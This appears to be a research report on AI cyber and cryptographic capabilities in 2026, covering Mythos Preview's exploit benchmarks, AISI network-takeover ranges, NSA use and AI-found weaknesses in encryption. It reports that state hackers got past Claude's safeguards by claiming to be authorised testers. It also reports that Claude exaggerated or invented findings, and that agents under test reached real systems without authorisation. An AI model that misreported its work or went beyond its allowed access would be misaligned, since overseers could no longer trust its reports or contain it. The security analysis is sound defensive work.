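Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let it prove later that it had them. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. From this the company estimated that the model had found over a thousand critical flaws. The estimate may be too high, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe reports first, and the rest may be less reliable. The model also failed at times. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

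Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This matters to security agencies because, if hacking skill comes with good programming, developers can't avoid it just by choosing not to train it, and every developer that builds a better programming model will also build a better hacking model.

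Only Anthropic knows what went into the training, and the word "explicitly" is open to some interpretation. Gary Marcus doubted that the model was a general advance. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes him as saying that it was "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had never claimed human-level general intelligence. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the model became good at hacking. Better evidence came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached a similar level in hacking within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, Britain's AI testing institute, also regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general gains.

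### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared that attackers would use it before defenders had repaired their software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company wanted safeguards against the most dangerous uses before any public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give the model instead to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. These include launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

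Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did, though they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they became a standard defensive tool. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that automated tests had missed despite running the faulty line five million times.

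Repairing flaws turned out to be slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Someone has to write and test a repair for each flaw, then persuade users to install it. Publishing a repair also lets anyone locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Mythos Preview could also turn flaws that were known but not yet widely repaired into exploits, so users have less time than before to install updates.

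In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger programme, which gives vetted security professionals access to Anthropic's strongest models with fewer blocking filters.

### Whether other models could do the same

In June 2026 more than 100 cyber security experts and executives told the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wrote to oppose an order restricting who could use Anthropic's newest models, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

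Anthropic had already answered a version of this argument in May. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) accept that other models can reach known flaws, but argue that Mythos Preview turns far more of them into complete exploits. They cite ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Models receive the fixes for 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, and must write an exploit for each. All the models could trigger the flaws, but under the same conditions only Mythos Preview took full control of the engine, which it did in 21 cases. One other model did so twice with its own specialised software. With some of the usual security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 past flaws in ExploitGym within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

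Both sides had something to gain, since the signatories wanted their tools back and Anthropic was describing its own product, although ExploitBench's academic authors verified its results. The two positions are also compatible. Many models could find flaws, which is mainly what a company auditing its code needs, but Mythos Preview had a clear lead in May at producing the working exploits that an attacker needs.

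Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected six to 18 months to pass before another company released a model comparable to Mythos, but OpenAI did so within weeks. OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer limits. Few people could use the most capable tools, but keeping access narrow now depended on restrictions at two companies.

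### AISI's simulated networks

All of these tests cover only a single program or computer. To measure whether models can take over a whole network, AISI built simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that runs from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

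AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the newer Mythos would come out this far ahead of the older one nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second range that the older one had failed, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it need not have been large. Over 32 steps, raising reliability from about 96% to 98% per step would roughly double the completion rate.

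AISI also tracks models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks, as one would expect if hacking skill grows out of programming skill.

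The estimate is weakest at the top of the scale, where the newest models are. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI caps the amount of text a model may process per task at a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

The ranges are easier than real networks. AISI starts the model inside the network, so it never has to get in. The simulated company is small and poorly protected, no security staff are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond.

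Some evidence comes from real networks, mostly from weaker models. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) covers a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they were security professionals doing authorised tests and had it do 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. These errors support doubts that models do as well in real networks as in tests. But the hackers found the model useful enough to run a campaign with it, more than six months before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic caught the hackers because they were using its servers, which users of an open-weight model don't need.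 AI agents under test have also reached real systems without authorisation.

AISI's ranges have little in common with the network of a bank that has a round-the-clock security team, but they might closely resemble the network of a small company or a local water utility.

### The NSA and the classified systems

The NSA has reportedly used Mythos for both defence and attack. It had access by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relays an Axios report that cites two sources. At the time, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Britain's intelligence services had access through AISI, according to the same report.

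The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The headline refers to operations against China and Iran, but the text says only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there, and that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. Semafor contrasted this with Glasswing, which offers the model to selected institutions for defence. The NSA was probably preparing Mythos for offensive work, but the public evidence doesn't show that Mythos has been used to break into any particular network.

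The best-known claim about the NSA's defensive use came from Senator Mark Warner. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He named the NSA's director, General Rudd, as his source. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release, and that social media users then shared the quotation without that context, as if an AI had attacked the agency.

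On 23 June a US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together under Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeated this account alongside Warner's words.

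Warner's "broke into" implies that the model built exploits and got in, whereas the official confirmed only that it found flaws. Neither version is firmly established, because Warner was passing on what Rudd had told him, the official spoke anonymously, and the NSA declined to comment. The official's version is more specific and more modest, which is a reason to prefer it. Finding flaws would still be serious, since the government presumably protects these systems better than most. It is unclear from either version how many flaws the model found, or whether it started with the source code or an account inside the network. Either would give it a large advantage over a foreign spy working from outside.

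Reuters also relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos in the dispute between Anthropic and the government. If the report is right, a contract dispute and an export order ended the agency's use of the model to test some of the country's most sensitive systems.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement, which the NSA lists as a call to act "swiftly". The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they said the timeline was months, not years.

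Satter, in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, called the three-page statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice, such as fixing software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the statement cited no classified sources for its timeline of "months". Readers had to take that timeline on trust, and the sentence containing it doesn't make clear what would happen in that time. CyberScoop took the sentence to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year, despite the companies' restrictions.

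The agencies' advice, though dull, is easier to defend than the lack of evidence. AISI had shown that models could take over weakly defended networks, and the agencies named weaknesses that make this easier, including old systems, slow patching and poor control over who can log in. Around the start of June, CISA had also cut the time that federal agencies have to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI. A deadline that short makes sense if a model can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours.

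Public estimates at the time also gave a timeline of months. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in six to 12 months, and CyberScoop estimated that open models were about six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. CyberScoop also reported that older commercial models and open models could already exploit some weaknesses, which suggests the warning came late for simpler attacks.

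By November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Saebo and colleagues had found three open-weight models that would try to build exploits for known flaws in ordinary web software and often succeeded. The estimate of "months" was about right for that kind of target. But the models received a description of each flaw, so the results don't show that anyone can now download a model that can find and exploit new flaws in browsers and operating systems, as Mythos Preview did in April.

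## From mathematical skill to weaknesses in encryption

Claude Mythos Preview became famous for finding programmers' mistakes. Encryption can also have weaknesses in its underlying mathematics, and in 2026 AI models began to find mathematical shortcuts for attacking it. Outside cryptographers judged the most prominent published shortcut to be far from practical, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept others secret.

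### How public-key encryption depends on hard problems

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, usually delivered by courier. Public-key encryption made the courier unnecessary. The recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

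RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, is the easiest method to follow. In a toy version, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The recipient raises 20 to the power 7 and divides by 22, which leaves the remainder 4, the original message. The 7 is the private key. The recipient worked it out from the two primes by subtracting one from each, multiplying the results to get 10, and finding a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10.

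An eavesdropper sees 22, 3 and 20. Anyone can factor 22 into 2 and 11 and then calculate the private key, 7. In real use, the number to be factored has more than 600 digits, and no published method can factor it on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

Other public-key methods rely on other mathematical problems. All public-key methods are slow, so a browser and a website typically use one only at the start of a connection, to agree on a shared key. They then encrypt the traffic with a faster cipher, usually AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Someone who can solve the public-key problem can recover the shared key and decrypt the whole conversation, even if AES is sound.

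Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried to solve them for decades and failed. In 1994, however, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could factor big numbers quickly. Nobody has built one large enough. In 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks by quantum ones.

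A model that can try thousands of approaches to a problem is a new way to attack an encryption method. It may find weaknesses that people missed. If it finds none, the method deserves somewhat more trust than before.

### How a mathematical weakness differs from a software bug

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) recalls in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that in 2014 a bug called Heartbleed let attackers read keys and passwords from the memory of servers that ran OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library. It was an emergency, but the mistake was in one program. The maintainers added a missing check, and administrators installed the new version and replaced their keys. Sites that used a different library didn't have the bug.

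A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses it, however carefully programmers wrote the code. Correcting the code cannot remove the weakness, because the programs already do what the standard requires. Engineers have to replace the method, and both ends of a connection must support the new one. A bank that drops the old method too soon, for example, locks out customers whose phones don't support its replacement.

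Some equipment can't switch to new algorithms. Many devices check the signature on their basic software, or firmware, each time they start, using a key or program that the manufacturer built into the chip. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the algorithms used for these checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buying such equipment now could mean costly hardware replacement later.

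Replacement also comes too late for messages that somebody has already copied. CBS News describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies store encrypted traffic that they can't yet read. If a diplomatic message from 2020 must stay secret until 2045, new encryption in 2027 won't protect a copy that has already been recorded. By contrast, a spy who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can't use that skill to read old messages, and can fool only devices that still accept the old signatures.

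Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening the assumption that a problem is hard doesn't necessarily break the encryption standard built on it. Her most extreme case is a proof that P = NP, which would mean roughly that any problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even then, she writes, the damage would depend on how efficiently someone could solve the problems in practice.

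### Secret mathematics at GCHQ and IBM

Intelligence agencies have long valued mathematics that nobody else knows. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that people could in principle send each other secret messages without sharing a key first. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found independently in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a key over an open line, a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published in 1976. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997.

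As far as outsiders know, GCHQ made little use of its lead. Academics independently reached the same ideas only a few years later.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. In a poorly designed cipher, certain differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The designers chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack but, after discussions with the NSA, kept their reason secret.

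Outsiders noticed that the tables had no published justification, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack. It worked well against several other ciphers, but DES was surprisingly resistant. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack, and said that publishing it would have reduced the American advantage in cryptography.

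For about 16 years, the NSA knew of an attack that most cipher designers didn't. It could have used the attack on foreign ciphers, though whether it did isn't public. The same knowledge also made DES stronger. So an agency can use one piece of mathematics both to protect its own side's codes and to attack everyone else's, as long as nobody else finds it. If commercial AI models can find such attacks, an agency can't count on keeping one secret for 16 years.

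### Attacks that are faster only in theory

Cryptographers often describe an attack by how the computing resources it needs grow as keys get longer, which they call its asymptotic cost. An attack is practical if somebody has the resources to run it against the keys people use. News reports in late 2026 often confused an attack's asymptotic cost with its practicality.

Suppose the best known attack on a cipher needs 2^(0.1n) steps, where n is the length of the key, and a mathematician then finds one that needs 2^((log₂ n)³) steps. The logarithm of n grows so slowly that even its cube eventually becomes smaller than 0.1n, so the new attack is asymptotically far better.

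| Key length n (invented example) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2^100 | 2^990 |
| 10,000 | 2^1,000 | 2^2,346 |
| 34,000 | 2^3,400 | 2^3,411 |
| 100,000 | 2^10,000 | 2^4,582 |

The new attack takes fewer steps than the old one only when n is above about 34,000. If everyone uses keys with n = 1,000, the new attack is slower by a factor of 2^890. The old attack is also impractical at that size, because it takes 2^100 steps, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

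Cryptographers would still study the new attack, because a small change to its formula could make it much faster. If someone reduced the cube to a square, the attack would need about 2^99 steps at n = 1,000 and would match the old one. Any further savings would then make real keys easier to break.

### What Anthropic's models found in July and November

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had found a better attack on a shortened version of AES and weaknesses in HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for more post-quantum signature methods. One purpose of such a search is to find problems in candidates while few people depend on them.

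AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with the shortest keys. Cryptographers test a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's attack covered seven of the ten rounds and was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. That is real progress on a cipher that experts have studied for more than 25 years. But even an 800-fold speedup would only reduce an attack of 2^100 steps to slightly more than 2^90, which is still out of reach, and the full cipher has three more rounds.

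On 30 November the company published four papers about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of a stack of identical boxes, but in hundreds of dimensions. If the grid is described in an inconvenient way, finding the grid point nearest to a given position appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards on such problems: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys small and the calculations fast. Without that pattern, unstructured lattices are less efficient, but an attacker has less to exploit.

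The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and several outside cryptographers on 16 November. By publication, some of these cryptographers had helped form the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that, against the two standards, the new attack needs "vastly more computation" than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

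CIRG gives the running time, ignoring minor factors, as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) grows like a power of k. The running time therefore rises unusually slowly as the blocks get larger. But in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is fixed at 256 and more security comes from adding blocks, so the attack's main advantage doesn't apply to them.

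The formula also leaves out a lot. With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) on its own would be only 2^64, a number of steps that large computing centres can manage. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. That number has 302 digits (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The terms left out of the formula must therefore raise the exponent from 64 to well over 1,000. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need.

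Researchers might reduce those hidden terms. CIRG expects improvements in the near future and says a key question is whether any of them will make systems in use easier to break. Anthropic said it had tried to turn the result into a practical threat and could not. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only what one company managed with its current models. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the panel, also expects improvements but thinks the gap to a practical attack remains very large, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, which relays interviews by Fortune.

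The papers' other findings were mostly good news. Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. NIST has already chosen a backup for ML-KEM, called HQC, that uses different mathematics. CIRG separately describes recent attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers as only slightly faster than exponential time. Those attacks build on an OpenAI result that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow.

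CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Daniele Micciancio, another member, said a company that stopped would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG also recommended the highest security level an application can support, and hybrids that combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. It wanted NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are slower.

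### Two descriptions of one threat

Two days later, the NSA warned in its own release that AI companies' discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

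The two texts don't strictly contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack that is very expensive, or that needs a few more years of work, would fit both texts. The NSA was addressing the owners of classified and military systems, whose secrets may have to last for decades and whose recorded traffic foreign intelligence services want most. The joint statement addressed the whole country, where a careless sentence could have started a run on banks. It also called its view a "current assessment", made in consultation with the companies, so the view may not hold next year.

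Many readers assumed that the government meant the lattice papers. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the push followed Anthropic's disclosure. Matishak and Martin more cautiously said the connection was unclear, noting that the NSA had spoken of "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. A US official then told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

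### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found

In a joint statement dated 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods now in use online. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

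By then neither the companies nor the agencies had named the affected encryption methods, or said how much computing an attack would need or whether it would require a quantum computer. The companies said they would not publish their own methods or the exact dates of discovery. Several people had named particular encryption methods in blog posts and on social media, but only from inference or unnamed sources. Some readers had drawn conclusions from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. That list is a poor clue because, as Matishak and Martin report, the guidance tells operators to remove methods that lack approval for national security systems and does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

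The companies that found the weaknesses, and agencies that consulted those companies, say the weaknesses are no immediate threat. This claim needs outside checking more than any other, and other information is only partly consistent with it. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027 rather than several years later, and would move critical systems sooner. That is expensive, and they probably wouldn't do it for a purely theoretical result. But they also had customers to reassure and a government asking everyone to hurry.

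The most important word in the statement for an intelligence agency may be "separately". Two companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, but the statement does not specify whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third developer with a similarly strong model could probably find them too, and the companies themselves noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If they found different ones, deployed cryptography apparently had more than one weakness that such models could find. In either case, keeping these results secret may give defenders only months or a few years, less than the 16 years for which the attack on DES-style ciphers stayed secret.

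### Executive Order 14412 and the move to new standards

The US government had begun to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography before these discoveries became public. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which is separate from the order on covered frontier models. Matishak and Martin report that it gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, but that the most valuable and sensitive systems must switch by 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. Otto's article on the NSA warning says instead that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The more detailed account is probably right, since a reporter could easily mistake the first deadline for the only one. Putting keys before signatures also makes sense, because every month of delay adds to the traffic that an adversary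 can record and read later.

Owners of national security systems have less time, because new equipment for these systems must use the quantum-resistant algorithms in the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list from 1 January 2027. The NSA announced further measures on 1 October, in line with the order, and issued its December warning 30 days before the purchasing rule took effect.

Under the December guidance, owners must first find out where they use cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the other steps, including putting CNSA 2.0 into purchasing contracts, dealing early with firmware signatures, and budgeting to replace hardware that can't be updated. New systems should have enough spare memory and processing power to accept different algorithms later. AI-found attacks make this ability to switch algorithms, called crypto-agility, more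 valuable because nobody can be sure which method they will break next. If an owner can't fix a system at once, the NSA wants it isolated and monitored. Larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap.

Civilian organisations look to NIST for guidance, and it issued a short statement on 3 December. According to Soghoian, NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to speed up "aggressively", and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. He notes that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published lattice work. In Britain, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also wanted organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but asked for "a measured approach". He reminded most users that improving their general cyber security was still important.

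The deadlines don't match the urgency of the warnings. The NSA wants owners to accelerate "immediately", and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish by the middle of 2027, but the earliest federal deadline for existing civilian systems is 2030. Google had set a target of 2029. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings, which he called a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. His view fits the federal dates better than it fits the companies' plans.

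### Rumours and the cryptocurrency market

The alarm began before any of the research was published. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Nature and The Guardian ran stories over the next few days. Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main paper and posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title. Nobody can turn such a fingerprint directly back into words, but anyone can calculate the fingerprints of likely titles and look for a match, and somebody had identified the title by the next morning.

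The lattice papers couldn't help thieves steal Bitcoin or Ethereum, because neither currency uses lattice signatures. Cryptocurrency investors had reason to worry because a digital signature is all that proves who may spend a coin. A thief who could forge signatures could take the money, and no bank would reverse the payment. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, said publicly before the release that the papers didn't put the two currencies at risk, to "help defuse economic uncertainty". Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, also said the research posed no immediate threat to either currency.

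Cryptocurrency developers drew different lessons from the papers. Some projects had planned to adopt lattice signatures as protection against quantum computers. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, thought the papers vindicated Ethereum's plan to use signatures based on hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints of data. These signatures are larger but depend on fewer mathematical assumptions. He told The Block that the resources the attack needed were "impractical, even galactic", but added that large constant factors had disappeared before. The Ethereum Foundation had already moved its target for resistance to quantum and AI attacks forward to mid-2028.

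The warnings of 2 December set off more rumours, and this time the people who knew the answer did not comment. On 3 December Elon Musk gave a warning, but a day later he said there was "no immediate risk". On 4 December Martin Shkreli, an investor once convicted of fraud, claimed that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it.

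### Criticism of the alarm and of the secrecy

Some critics thought the alarm was unwarranted. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency company Helius, called the lattice result a "nothingburger" both before and after he could read it. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, accused Anthropic and everyone who had kept the secret for weeks of causing needless panic. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left "random folks" like him to reassure the public. Knodel mostly blamed the commentators for not waiting a few days for the papers.

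These critics were largely right about the lattice papers. The attack is useless against real systems, and Anthropic could have said early on that no deployed system was at risk. But some also concluded that the companies had nothing else. Mowshowitz replied that they were wrong, and the statement of 5 December supports him. Two days before that statement, Geller reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and there is still no public evidence that it has. The companies have admitted to weaknesses, which can exist long before anyone can exploit them.

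The objection to the secrecy is harder to answer. Soghoian complains that people have to work from "breadcrumbs", because NIST has given no details and he understands that the experts who know more have sworn not to talk. He fears a replacement effort like the one before the year 2000, when engineers rewrote software that couldn't handle the new date, but rushed through without the years of planning and testing. The rush could itself cause outages. Organisations also can't tell which of their systems to fix first if they don't know which method is weak.

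OpenAI and Anthropic defend both the research and their silence about the findings. They say cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who wrote in Fortune that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

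Goldwasser's argument supports doing the research, but it gives less support to keeping the results secret for long. If adversaries will find the same results anyway, secrecy mainly leaves defenders uninformed. The best argument for secrecy is that knowing which encryption method is weak helps attackers. Someone with a strong model and a large budget could focus on that method instead of searching everywhere. Naming the method would help defenders too, but attackers can usually move faster than a government can replace its hardware. This justifies delaying disclosure while the most important systems switch to other methods, though the justification weakens as other developers catch up.

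CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. This would avoid part of the dilemma, because engineers could use a list of methods that had survived a serious attempt to choose what to switch to, without anyone describing an attack. Attackers would learn something too, since a method missing from the list would look suspicious. The joint statement provides a little of this information by saying that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

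Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency has said it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed little about its codebreaking. Soghoian argues that if the NSA found them earlier and kept them for its own use, it bears some blame for the present rush, because industry thought it had far more time. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could know, but the history of DES makes the question reasonable. He thinks the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws is little help here, because it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

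## From reasoning skill to automated AI research and weapons science

Reasoning models might also affect national security by speeding up AI research and helping with weapons science. The public evidence for either effect is weaker than the evidence on software flaws.

A browser's maker can reproduce and fix a flaw that a model finds, and AISI can watch a model take over a simulated network. Most figures on AI research come from companies assessing themselves, and the most thorough outside test covered only two projects. On weapons science, only nine people succeeded in the main public experiment, and governments keep nuclear test results secret.

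### How models could speed up their own development

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, such as a new way to score training attempts. They write the code, test the change on a small model and, if the results look good, add it to the next large training run. A model that programs well can write the code and run the tests, so researchers can try more changes each month. The next model should then be better, including at helping with research.

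People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines a more precise idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computers. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this need not follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

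A state would care because the loop makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one country's models are six months behind another's, and some measure of ability doubles every four months. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2.8. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months in both countries, the same six-month lead becomes a factor of eight. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power, including between states. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which years of progress take months, and says the national security implications "could be enormous".

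Agencies that monitor AI through hardware, such as by counting a rival's chips, might also miss such rapid progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that most proposals for governing AI focus on computer chips, whereas better software could make existing chips much more productive.

The loop doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, because followers can catch up, as OpenAI did when it matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and distillation makes this easier. But the loop does give a government more reason to protect its companies' research methods and model weights from theft.

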